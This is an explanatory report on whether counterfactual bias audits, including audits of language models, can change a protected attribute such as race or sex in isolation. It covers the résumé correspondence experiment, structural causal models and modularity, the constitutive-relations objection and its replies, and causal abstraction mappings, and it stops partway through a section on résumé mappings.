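# Isolating a protected attribute in bias audits of language models: the modularity problem and stated cue-to-attribute mappings

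## What it means for an audit to change one attribute and nothing else

A counterfactual bias audit tests whether a decision-maker treats people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or ethics forbids worse treatment. The auditor takes one case, such as a job application, writes a second version that differs only in the applicant's race or sex, and compares the two answers. When the decision-maker is a language model, it receives only cues to the attribute, which are pieces of text, such as a name, a dialect, a postcode or an explicit label, from which a reader or a model may infer it. Researchers disagree about whether changing a cue amounts to changing the attribute, and about whether it is possible to change the attribute alone.

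### The résumé experiment

Audits of language models copy the correspondence experiment, a method economists had already developed to study human employers. The experimenter sends out documents that are identical except for a cue to a protected attribute, then compares the responses. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés and recorded which ones led to interview invitations.

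Bertrand and Mullainathan began with résumés that real job seekers had posted online. They removed the names and contact details, replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city, and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. For most advertisements, they sent two résumés from each pool, randomly assigning an African-American-sounding name to one résumé in each pair and a white-sounding name to the other. They chose names with the most lopsided ratios between the two groups in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places around Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, although the birth records showed that they were distinctively Black.

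Applicants with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 per cent, a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.50. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a white-sounding name helped an applicant as much as about eight more years of experience. Better credentials also helped applicants with African-American-sounding names less. Their callback rate rose from 6.19 per cent in the weaker pool to 6.70 per cent in the stronger one, an increase small enough to be chance, while the rate for white-sounding names rose from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent.

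Earlier audits had sent pairs of actors to interviews, matched on traits such as height, dialect and dress. Critics objected that no amount of coaching makes two people alike. Sending résumés instead of actors avoids this problem. Because a random draw assigned the names to the résumés, the work histories under the two kinds of name were the same on average, so the gap in callbacks must come from the names.

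Attributing the difference in callbacks to race, rather than only to the names, is a further step, and Bertrand and Mullainathan describe their result both ways. They write that the design guarantees that any difference is "caused solely by the race manipulation", but note in a footnote that the effects are technically effects of how a name sounds. They considered other cues, such as membership of a minority organisation, and rejected them as likely to convey more than race. They also warn that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with racially distinctive names are not the average African American. Later readers usually attribute the difference to race without comment. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, write that changing the names changed the callbacks and that "in this sense, race caused worse treatment".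 Specifying that sense requires a definition of changing one thing.

### Models, interventions and modularity

The standard definition uses a structural causal model. This is a list of variables with an equation for each, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the example of weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. With invented but realistic numbers, A in kilometres and T in degrees Celsius, the model might be:

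A := U_A

T := 15 − 6.5 × A + U_T

The sign := means "gets its value from" and works in one direction only. U_A and U_T are the noise terms.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the usual notation, do(A = 2) replaces the equation for altitude, A, with A := 2 and keeps the equation for temperature, T, which then gives 2 degrees plus noise. This corresponds to carrying the station up a mountain. The intervention do(T = 20) replaces the temperature equation instead, which corresponds to putting a heater beside the thermometer, and the altitude stays the same. The model is causal because it distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Reading 20 degrees off the thermometer is evidence about the altitude, since warm stations tend to be low, but producing that reading with a heater is not.

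Randomised experiments are attempts at interventions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a drug trial in which a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly assigned names by random draw. Family normally influences both a person's name and their schooling, but in the experiment the name depended only on the draw.

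All this assumes modularity, which means that an intervention on one variable, made by striking out a single equation, is not also an intervention on another variable in the model. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher Woodward turns this assumption into a test called independent fixability. A set of variables passes if an intervention could set each variable to any value it can take, while separate interventions set the others to any values they can take. "Could" here includes more than nature allows. No weather station at 3 kilometres averages 30 degrees, but the description isn't contradictory and a big enough heater would produce that temperature, so altitude and temperature pass.

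Woodward takes his example of failure from the philosopher David Lewis. One variable records whether a person says hello, and another records whether the person says hello loudly. No experiment can set the second to "yes" and the first to "no", because saying hello loudly by definition includes saying hello.

A thing and its parts can pass Woodward's test, which is whether the values of the variables describing them can be combined. Ion channels, for example, are parts of a nerve cell's membrane. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across the whole membrane at levels they chose, and measured how the conductance of the channels responded. Although the channels are inside the membrane, voltage and conductance are different quantities, and every combination of their values is possible.

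"Modularity" sometimes also refers to a different principle, which is the usual meaning in the machine learning literature. Schölkopf and colleagues call it the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It sets two separate requirements for the mechanisms that generate a system's variables: changing one must not change the others, and knowing one must give no information about the others. In the weather example, the mechanisms are the distribution of altitudes, P(A), and the rule that produces temperature from altitude, P(T | A). Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitudes, but the rule is nearly the same in both because it reflects the physics of air.

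The principle overlaps with independent fixability, and Schölkopf and colleagues count the ability to intervene separately on each variable among its consequences, but it is a stronger requirement. Suppose a weather service placed its stations so as to record an even spread of temperatures. The stations' altitudes would then carry information about the physical rule linking altitude to temperature, which violates the principle, but anyone could still move a station uphill. An audit can tolerate that kind of violation but not a failure of independent fixability, because then the operation the auditor claims to perform does not exist. In a later version of their paper, Mossé and colleagues use "modularity" to mean independent fixability and set the other principle aside, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on.

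Correlation breaks neither requirement. Race and postcode go together in most American cities, and an auditor can still type any postcode under any name.

### Causes and constituents

The failures that matter for audits come from constitutive relations, in which one thing is part of what makes up another, rather than its cause or effect. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an old example from philosophy. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. "The object was crimson" and "the object was red" are both correct explanations of why it pecked.

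The first model has two variables, the colour of an object and whether a bird pecks it. When someone paints the object blue, the bird stops pecking. The painter acted only on the object, and the new colour changed the bird's behaviour through its sight and training. The model is modular because the painter can change the colour without directly changing the pecking, so the result shows that colour causes pecking.

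In a model whose two variables are an object's colour (red or blue) and its exact shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise), the colour cannot be changed while the shade is held fixed. A crimson object cannot become blue and stay crimson, because crimson is a shade of red. The shade can change without the colour, as when a crimson object is repainted scarlet. But when the object goes from red to blue, the change in shade is part of the change in colour, so there is no separate effect of colour on shade to measure.

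Either description alone gives a good causal model of the pecking. Including colour and shade as separate variables in the same model causes problems, because it treats them as if one could affect the other.

An auditor therefore has to know whether a name only signals race or is part of what race consists in. If it only signals race, swapping the name leaves race unchanged. If having a name like Lakisha is part of what being Black in America consists in, as Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann have argued, swapping the name already changes race to some extent. A model that treats name and race as separate variables then makes the same mistake as one that treats shade and colour as separate variables. Woodward's test requires that each variable can be set independently of the others. Names may not fail it as clearly as shades do, since there are Black men called Greg but no object is both crimson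 and blue. A single cue is at most one part of the attribute, so one response has been to specify which combinations of cues make it up.

### A definition of fairness that needs the attribute on its own

The same assumption sits inside one of the best-known formal definitions of a fair algorithm. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other things the algorithm can observe, U for background factors nobody observes and Ŷ for the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every prediction y and every other value a′ the attribute could take,

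P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that an intervention has set A to a′. Both sides condition on the same values because the comparison concerns one person and that person's actual data.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, which an example from Kusner and colleagues illustrates. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a taste for red cars, X. People of a certain race also like red cars more, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and a driver has A = 1 and X = 3. The first step, abduction, infers U from the data, which gives U = 2. The second, action, replaces the equation for A with A = 0. The third, prediction, runs the model again with these values and gives X = 2. An insurer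 who prices on the car alone would use 3 for the actual driver and 2 for the counterfactual one. This insurer is unfair under the definition because leaving race out of the formula makes the price depend on race. An insurer who prices on X − A would use 2 in both cases.

The action step requires the attribute to be separable from everything else. It replaces the equation for A and keeps the equation for X, and Kusner and colleagues add that any resulting difference in X "must be caused by variations on A only". This seems harmless in the example because nobody thinks that driving a red car is part of belonging to a race. If X is instead the driver's first name, the equation for X treats the name as an effect of race. But if the name is part of what race consists in, setting A already changes X before the prediction step begins, and the difference in X is not an effect that the equation could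 describe.

"Everything else fixed" also means something different in counterfactual fairness than in the résumé experiment. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the attribute does not causally affect. If segregation influences where people live, changing an applicant's race may also change their postcode. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead assigned addresses at random, independently of the names. The two procedures can therefore reach different conclusions about the same employer, though both need some way to set the attribute by itself.

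### What an audit of a language model might claim to change

An auditor who replaces "Emily Walsh" with "Lakisha Washington" in a prompt could be claiming to have changed the prompt's wording, the model's internal estimate of who the applicant is, or the applicant's race.

An auditor can safely claim that two prompts differ only in the name. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output depends on that sequence and on the random draws used to choose its own words. The auditor can list the tokens of both prompts and check that only the name differs. In one respect, this test is better than the field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they compared averages over many employers. An auditor can give the same model both prompts as often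 as the budget allows, starting afresh each time. If the answers differ by more than the random draws explain, the auditor can conclude that the name made the difference without relying on a theory of race.

A model's internal estimate of an attribute is harder to change in isolation. The model may internally represent an applicant as probably Black or probably a woman, and many auditors want to know how that representation affects the answer. Changing the name does not set the representation directly, and it may also shift the model's guesses about schooling, age or parents' income, in which case the auditor cannot tell which guess changed the answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan had a similar target when they wrote of manipulating employers' *perception* of race. Targeting perceived race instead of race does not obviously help with modularity. Mossé and colleagues think the same problem recurs,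 because if names and schools are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving the name and the school. They quote an audit of language models in which Gaebler and colleagues (2024) concede that it is hard to define "what it would even mean" to manipulate a model's perception of race in isolation from other factors.

Discrimination, as ordinarily understood, concerns the applicant's own race. On the causal account that Mossé and colleagues start from, a person suffers direct discrimination only if their possession of the attribute causes the worse treatment. An employer's belief about an applicant's race can be wrong, as with an employer who mistakes a white woman called Lakisha for a Black woman and rejects her application. Most audits have no real applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan invented theirs, so they had no one's race to change and instead varied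 the name at the top of the résumé. Drawing a conclusion about race from that change requires a premise about how names and race are related, which the experiment itself cannot supply.

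## The argument that race and sex cannot be isolated in a causal model, and the replies

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that no such premise can rescue the usual reading of an audit, in which race is one variable in a causal model and the name is another. Mossé and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. A person suffers direct discrimination only if a protected attribute causes their worse treatment.
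2. Causal models require modularity.
3. Names, schooling and dress partly constitute race or sex, and a model of an audit often has to include them, because the auditor changes some of them and holds others fixed.
4. A causal model therefore cannot express a claim of discrimination, since it would have to contain the attribute alongside its own parts.

The modularity problem arises only when the auditor adds the name, the college and the job history to a model that already contains race. The social construction of race does not produce the problem by itself.

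### Race as a treatment

The statistician Paul Holland held that race cannot be a cause in an experiment, because nobody can expose a person to a race as a doctor exposes a patient to a drug. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards this difficulty as merely practical. In a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man, and audits use names for the same purpose.

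Her own objection is that such a test requires two applicants who are identical except for race, so race must be something small enough to change on its own, such as a skin colour or a name. Most academics say they believe instead that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories and made certain physical and cultural signs matter. On that view, a name marks a social position that affects how people interpret the rest of the application, so changing the name does not leave an otherwise identical applicant.

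Kohler-Hausmann also denies that a causal test could detect discrimination without a moral judgement. She counts "discrimination" as a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "coward" and "brutality" that both describe and judge. She defines an act as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. An employer who picks applicants at random may be irrational, but does not discriminate. Applying the definition requires an account of what the category is and a theory of how its members ought to be treated. She acknowledges that she leaves both for other work.

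Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audits can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that Black and white applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. In her view, the evidence depends on that moral conviction, and audits never isolate race.

### Sex and the choice of department

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, applied the objection to causal diagrams. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. He proposes that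 the last arrow, the direct effect, represents intentional discrimination. One way to measure it is to fix the department and change only the sex, which for mathematics gives

P(admitted | do(sex = male), do(department = maths)) − P(admitted | do(sex = female), do(department = maths))

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann identify two assumptions in this calculation. The first is that sex is a trait a person has apart from their career aims and choice of department. The second is that sex keeps its meaning when someone intervenes on these aims and choices, so that being a woman would mean the same in a world where mathematics attracted as many women as men. They reject both assumptions, arguing that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex currently means as a social status and is exactly what opponents of discrimination want to change.

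Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about religion, where it is easier to see. Suppose a diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to attendance at Sunday Mass, and an intervention makes all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturday instead. If the diagram were modular, the rest of Catholicism would stay as it was. They compare such interventions to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves hydroxide rather than water.

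Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of attached earlobes to argue that social practices are part of the category. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps wrong, but nobody would think of a law against earlobe discrimination. Such a law would start to make sense if society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, even though only the practices around the trait would have changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a group the law has reason to protect must consist in more than a shared trait.

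The earlobe example supports a conclusion too weak to undermine audits. It shows that social practices make a category matter, but people in the imagined society would still belong to the category by having attached earlobes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves distinguish what makes Catholicism the religion it is from what makes John a Catholic. They also grant that Clara can be a Catholic who rejects the Pope, and that an experimenter could easily describe her to a decision-maker. Clara's religion and her opinion of the Pope therefore pass Woodward's test of independent fixability.

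Their answer is that researchers study Clara only as evidence about Catholics in general, and that the papacy remains a Catholic institution whatever she thinks of it. This is a good reason to distrust predictions about a world with different categories. But a résumé experiment changes one application and leaves society's categories unchanged. Showing that such an experiment is ill-formed requires the stronger claim that a name or a college is part of an individual's own race or sex.

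### Diagrams of what a category consists in

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of constitutive relations. A cause comes before its effect, whereas the parts of a thing make it up at a single moment, as one oxygen and two hydrogen atoms make up a water molecule. A constitutive diagram of sex would show the practices, beliefs and social relations that give the category its meaning. People could use it to ask how that meaning would change if one part changed, for instance if mathematics stopped being a male subject. They could then argue about which ways of treating men and women are wrong, given what the category is.

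Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe this kind of diagram but don't work one out for race or sex. They also don't say how to decide which features belong in it or how to use it to reach a verdict on a particular employer. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that giving up the causal test altogether would severely weaken legal protection. American employers are usually allowed to reject an applicant simply because they dislike the person, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish rejection because of race from rejection for other reasons. A complaint is weaker if the employer would have treated the applicant the same way whatever their race.

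The proposed replacement may itself be causal. Mossé and colleagues discuss a child, Oona, whose parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". One can ask whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, or if the norms of childhood were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann favour the second kind of question, but it is also causal because it still compares an outcome under two conditions.

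### Ancestry and appearance alone

People who agree that race is a social construct disagree about how much of a person's situation is part of their race. Mossé and colleagues distinguish thin from thick accounts. On a thin account, social practices explain why racial categories exist and what follows from belonging to one, but only appearance and ancestry determine who belongs. On a thick account, membership also depends on social facts about the person. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, listed seven criteria that people use: bodily appearance, ancestry, awareness of one's ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Another philosopher, Paul Taylor, includes a person's position in the employment, insurance and housing conditions associated with their appearance and ancestry.

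On the thin account, names and schooling are not parts of race, which removes much of the modularity problem. Parents of a certain ancestry tend to choose certain names, so a name is an effect of race, and the two can share a causal model as altitude and temperature do. The thin account is also compatible with the earlobe example, since social practices can still explain why the category deserves protection. Theories on which races are genetic clusters avoid the modularity problem in the same way.

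Thin accounts have difficulty with people who pass as members of another race, and with people whose racial classification changes when they move. Thick accounts have the opposite difficulty, because they seem to imply that a white student could become partly Black by enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that something can be part of what race consists in without being enough to change a person's race.

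A more serious problem is that the thin account needs a separate defence for each protected attribute. It is plausible that race consists in ancestry and appearance, but much less plausible that religion does, since much of being Catholic is believing and practising. Even for race, an auditor who adopts the thin account still has to explain why swapping names tests for racial discrimination if it leaves race unchanged.

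### Perceived race as the cause

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the treatment in such studies is the decision-maker's perception of race. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant without changing the applicant. They place the treatment at "the moment the decider first perceives a unit's race", so anything determined before then cannot be an effect of that perception.

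This reply changes the definition of discrimination by making perceived race, rather than race, the cause of the worse treatment. Weinberger thinks it ties the test too closely to what one person perceives at one moment. We can conclude from a gap in callbacks that an employer discriminated without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the name. Replacing race with perceived race also fails in larger causal models. If earlier discrimination kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, race helps to explain those qualifications, but the present employer's perception of race does not.

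Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the original problem returns inside the decision-maker's head. They consider a prosecutor who reads files and decides whether to charge the people in them. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Here Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (Black or white), X is everything else about the person and the case, and E is the average over many cases. Because the formula uses the same x on both sides, it assumes that the prosecutor perceives the rest of the file the same way whatever race they perceive.

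To show how an attempt to vary one trait alone can fail, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, and records who screams. Some people see the woman with a pointed hat and warts, and others see her without them. The first group sees a witch casting a spell, and the second sees a lady talking to herself with a branch in her hand. Ursula may think she varied only whether the woman looked like a witch, but she did not hold the stick-waving constant, because the two groups saw it as different acts.

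Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological studies that suggest race works similarly. Kunda and Thagard (1996) reported that people more readily see a push as violent when they think the person pushing is Black. In the other direction, Freeman and colleagues (2011) found that observers were more likely to categorise people in high-status clothes as white. In other experiments, distinctively Black names also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records.

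If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, then adjusting for class removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. A researcher may still want to adjust for class to compare defendants in similar circumstances, but that choice depends on a view about which defendants deserve the same treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes and which comparisons they think are fair. They do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible.

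The psychological evidence does not settle whether the extra beliefs are parts of perceiving race or effects of it. If a name leads a reader to guess that an applicant grew up poor, an experimenter can add a line saying that both parents are surgeons and see whether the decision changes. Beliefs that an experimenter can set separately pass Woodward's test, and an ordinary causal model can treat them as consequences of the name. The push is a harder case, because readers may interpret it through race even when it is described more fully. But a causal model could include that interpretation as a step between perceived race and the decision to charge. The 2024 argument shows that researchers are often vague about the effect they want to measure, but it is less convincing as proof that no such effect can exist.

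### Race as a bundle of parts

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accepted that race has social parts and proposed that researchers study those parts. They called race a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can change. On this approach, race and its parts don't have to appear in the same model. A model of a résumé experiment can include the name, the college and the callback without a variable for race as a whole, so no variable overlaps with its own parts.

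The drawback is that the experiment measures the effect of one stick, and Sen and Wasow offer no rule for inferring the effect of the bundle from it. Weinberger adds that their account does not explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan took such care to choose names that signaled race to employers. A name that matters because of what readers infer from it is a proxy, a word Sen and Wasow themselves use, and a proxy is distinct from the thing it stands for.

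Kohler-Hausmann raises a different worry, that changing one stick may change how the others make up the bundle. Mossé and colleagues give the example of an audit that sends employers in a city a huge number of applications under the name Jamal. Employers might revise their idea of who has that name, and the name would no longer signal race as it did before. This could matter for a sweeping policy, but a few thousand résumés are unlikely to have such an effect. Mossé and colleagues keep the idea of a bundle and supply the missing rule by stating a mapping from the parts to the whole.

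### Names as signals

Weinberger treats a name as a signal of race, a cue that reliably tracks a person's race in ordinary life but is not part of that person's race. His schema has three variables: the category C, the signal S and the outcome Y. The experimenter gives S the value it would have had if C had been different, replacing a name the applicant plausibly has as a Black person with one they plausibly would have had as a white person. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the information that normally goes with another race. An ordinary intervention on S would instead cut its connection to C, and the employer could learn nothing about race from a name chosen without regard to it.

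He compares this to the art market. Buyers pay more for an authentic painting than for a nearly indistinguishable forgery, and that difference in value is a social construct. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect of authenticity on price, but an experimenter could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Even so, a painting's authenticity is not the same thing as what its listing says.

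An experimenter can sometimes block the signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark, so darkness would block that information without making any driver appear to be of another race. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

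Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's own examples to argue against her. She imagined a society in which people called Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who concluded that the capes cause pedestrians to step aside would miss the social order behind the behaviour. Weinberger agrees, but points out that lending the cape and stick to a commoner would be a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat Royals differently.

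In reply, Weinberger denies that names are parts of race. Mossé and colleagues object that this denial must extend beyond names, because an audit also holds fixed the applicant's college, field of work and other features that a thick account counts as parts of the attribute. To include all these features in a model with the attribute, Weinberger would have to treat each one as a signal of the attribute rather than a part of it, which seems to leave nothing for the attribute to consist in. In an earlier version of their paper, they made the milder objection that Weinberger ends up with a thin account of race.

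The milder complaint is the more convincing one. On Weinberger's account, race can still be a status that a society takes a person to have, whatever signs reveal it. But a painting's authenticity depends on who painted it, and some comparable fact must make it true that a person has a racial status. Ancestry is the obvious candidate. Weinberger declines to take a position on what race is, so his reply leaves either a thin account of race or a status with no explanation of what confers it. The reply also has a drawback in particular cases, as he acknowledges. Because he requires the perception to be accurate, a white applicant whom an employer rejects after mistaking them for Black would not count as a victim of racial discrimination.

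Weinberger accepts that some situations contain too many signals for this method. After the first presidential debate of 2016, a group of academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and a woman spoke Donald Trump's, each copying the original gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that viewers had judged the real Clinton without regard to her sex, because people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman. A better test would also have adjusted the smiling, then the voice and the posture, and so on with no obvious end. Weinberger concludes that the causal question has no clear meaning when the list of signals is open-ended. He thinks the question does have a clear meaning in the résumé experiment, where employers had no independent way to learn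 the applicant's race.

Mossé and colleagues consider even this optimistic, because a name can change how a reader interprets the university or home town listed below it. That evidence is a problem for the claim that only one belief changed. It is less of a problem for Weinberger's claim that race affected the decision through the name, since a changed interpretation of the home town could be part of how race had that effect.

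### Holding the attribute fixed

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which do not need modularity because they do not intervene on race or sex. They keep every equation of the causal model and identify different starting conditions that would have led to a different outcome.

In their simplest example, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group and to anyone else whose qualification score is above zero. Scores follow a standard normal distribution in both groups. Take an applicant, keep their group fixed, draw a new score at random, and look only at the draws that lead to an offer. For a majority applicant these can be any score, with an average of 0. For a minority applicant they are all positive, with an average of about 0.8. Bynum and colleagues call the predictor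 fair between groups g and g′ if, for every outcome y*,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g′)

G is the group, Ŷ* is the decision in the imagined case, and S* is the set of changeable features that count as a person's opportunities, here the redrawn score. The employer fails the test, which doesn't require imagining an applicant of another race. A related measure compares how much people in each group would have to change their qualifications to get a different decision.

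The method assesses opportunity and effort instead of using the causal definition of discrimination, which can lead to different verdicts. Bynum and colleagues tried four predictors on data about American law students, including one that decided at random and one that satisfied the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues. When they counted the entrance-exam score among a student's opportunities, none of the four passed. A random decision treats nobody worse because of race, so its failure reflects unequal scores and is not evidence against the decision-maker. Bynum and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that fairness would then require changing whatever produced the inequality. The method still requires the moral choice that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state, since someone has to decide which features count as opportunities.

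### Whether race is one cause

Even if race can appear in a causal model, it may not be a single cause. Mossé and colleagues report two doubts that the philosopher Tolbert raised in 2024. The first is that an applicant's race could change in many ways, whose effects may differ so much that "the effect of race" explains little. For example, changing an applicant's name from Greg to Jamal might lower the chance of an interview by a very different amount than changing their university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. The second doubt is about positivity, the requirement that every group in a comparison include some people at each level of the other variables. Race and economic position are so closely connected in America that some comparisons researchers want to make may include hardly anyone.

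These doubts apply to both thin and thick accounts, because they do not depend on whether a name is a part, a signal or an effect of race. An auditor can largely measure the first by changing race in several ways and checking how far the results agree. If the results disagree widely, the auditor can still report the effect of each change but has little basis for combining the effects into one figure for race.

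### A decision-maker that only reads text

A language model never meets an applicant and can only infer things about the person from text, which affects each of the replies.

Greiner and Rubin's proposal seems to fit this case well, because a model could only infer the applicant's race. But a model has no clear equivalent of their moment of first perception. It may draw on a name, a club and a postcode together, and may never assign the applicant a race. As with human readers, it is also unclear what a perception of race includes. A name could change how the model interprets a gap in employment, so the auditor cannot assume that the rest of the prompt has the same meaning in both versions.

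Weinberger's method carries over to language models with fewer changes. A name in an invented application doesn't track any real person's race, but he requires only that names track race among the people whose applications the model will eventually read. His warning about open-ended lists of signals also applies. A short prompt with a name and a list of jobs resembles the résumé experiment, but a long conversation is closer to the Clinton debate, because the user's dialect, interests and family stories may all suggest a race.

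The idea of a bundle fits text well because an auditor can edit a name, a dialect or a college separately. The worry about flooding the job market mostly does not apply to language models. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed during a test, so a million applications from people called Jamal will not change how it responds to the next one in a fresh conversation. The worry would apply if a company later trained the model on those applications.

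The thin account makes the auditor's causal model easy to write down, but it also implies that editing a prompt changes no one's race, because the prompt contains only names and descriptions from which a reader might infer a face or ancestry. A thick account does not solve this problem, since an invented application is still not a person whose race could change. Positivity is easy to satisfy in one sense, because an auditor can write any combination of name, income and schooling. However, some combinations may describe almost no real people, and the auditor then has to argue that the model's treatment of them matters.

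An auditor can use backtracking without making any claim about changing race. The auditor could keep the name fixed, improve the qualifications until the model recommends an interview, and then repeat the procedure with another name. If Lakisha needs stronger qualifications than Emily to be recommended, the model is applying different standards to the two names.

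## Stating what the attribute consists of: causal abstraction as an answer

Most of the replies so far either put race and names into one causal model or take race out of it. Mossé and colleagues think the mistake is using a single model. They propose two models, one containing the protected attribute and the other containing the features that make it up, with a written rule for translating between them. They first worked this out for race and later rewrote the paper around gender, but they also mean it to cover disability, religion and other attributes. They accept their opponents' premise that gender is a social status and that names, clothes and schooling can be parts of it.

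### Two models and a rule

The bird that pecks at red objects shows why a second model might help. Colour and shade violate modularity only when they are in the same model. If each has its own model, modularity only has to hold within each one. Changing the colour still changes the shade, but this is expected because both models describe the same object, the shade model in more detail.

Causal modellers call the rule joining the models an "alignment", which has nothing to do with making AI systems follow human values. "Stated mapping" is a plainer name. Formally, a mapping τ takes values of the variables in the low-level model, which holds the details, to values of the variables in the high-level model:

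τ(X₁ = x₁, …, X_k = x_k) = (Y₁ = y₁, …, Y_ℓ = y_ℓ)

The X's are the detailed variables and the Y's are the coarse ones. A mapping can merge several values into one, combine several variables into one, or ignore a variable. The colour mapping only merges values, taking crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

Nothing in this definition makes a mapping sensible. Someone could map crimson and cyan to "red", and scarlet and turquoise to "blue". The useful mappings are those with causal consistency, which means that intervening in the low-level model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model:

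τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I)

Here I is an intervention on the detailed variables, τ(I) is its translation, and each P gives the probabilities of the outcomes after the intervention. If the equation holds for every I, Mossé and colleagues call the high-level model an abstraction of the low-level one.

The colour mapping passes because repainting a crimson object cyan stops the pecking, and so does the translated intervention, changing red to blue. The scrambled mapping fails because it would count both scarlet and turquoise as "blue". The bird pecks at only one of them, so the mapping couldn't determine what happens when an object becomes "blue".

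### How close is close enough

Few real categories could pass an exact test, so Mossé and colleagues also give a looser one. A mapping is approximately consistent, with tolerance ε, if for every intervention I

D(τ(P_low^I), P_high^τ(I)) < ε

D measures the distance between two probability distributions. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. When the only outcomes are yes and no, total variation is the difference in the probability of a yes.

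Suppose a less reliable bird pecks at every crimson object but at only 90 per cent of scarlet ones. A mapping that groups both shades as red has to use one figure for both. The best figure, 95 per cent, is off by 5 points for each shade, so the mapping passes with a tolerance of 6 points and fails with one of 4. In general, a mapping can pass only if the tolerance is at least half the spread between the cases it groups together.

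### Two mappings for a résumé

The low-level model of a job application contains everything about the applicant, including name, education, work history, clothes, make-up and birthday. Mossé and colleagues define two mappings from this model. The gender mapping, τ_gen, is based on a theory of what gender consists of, and it uses features such as name, clothes and education but discards the birthday. The audit mapping, τ_audit, keeps only what appears on the résumé.

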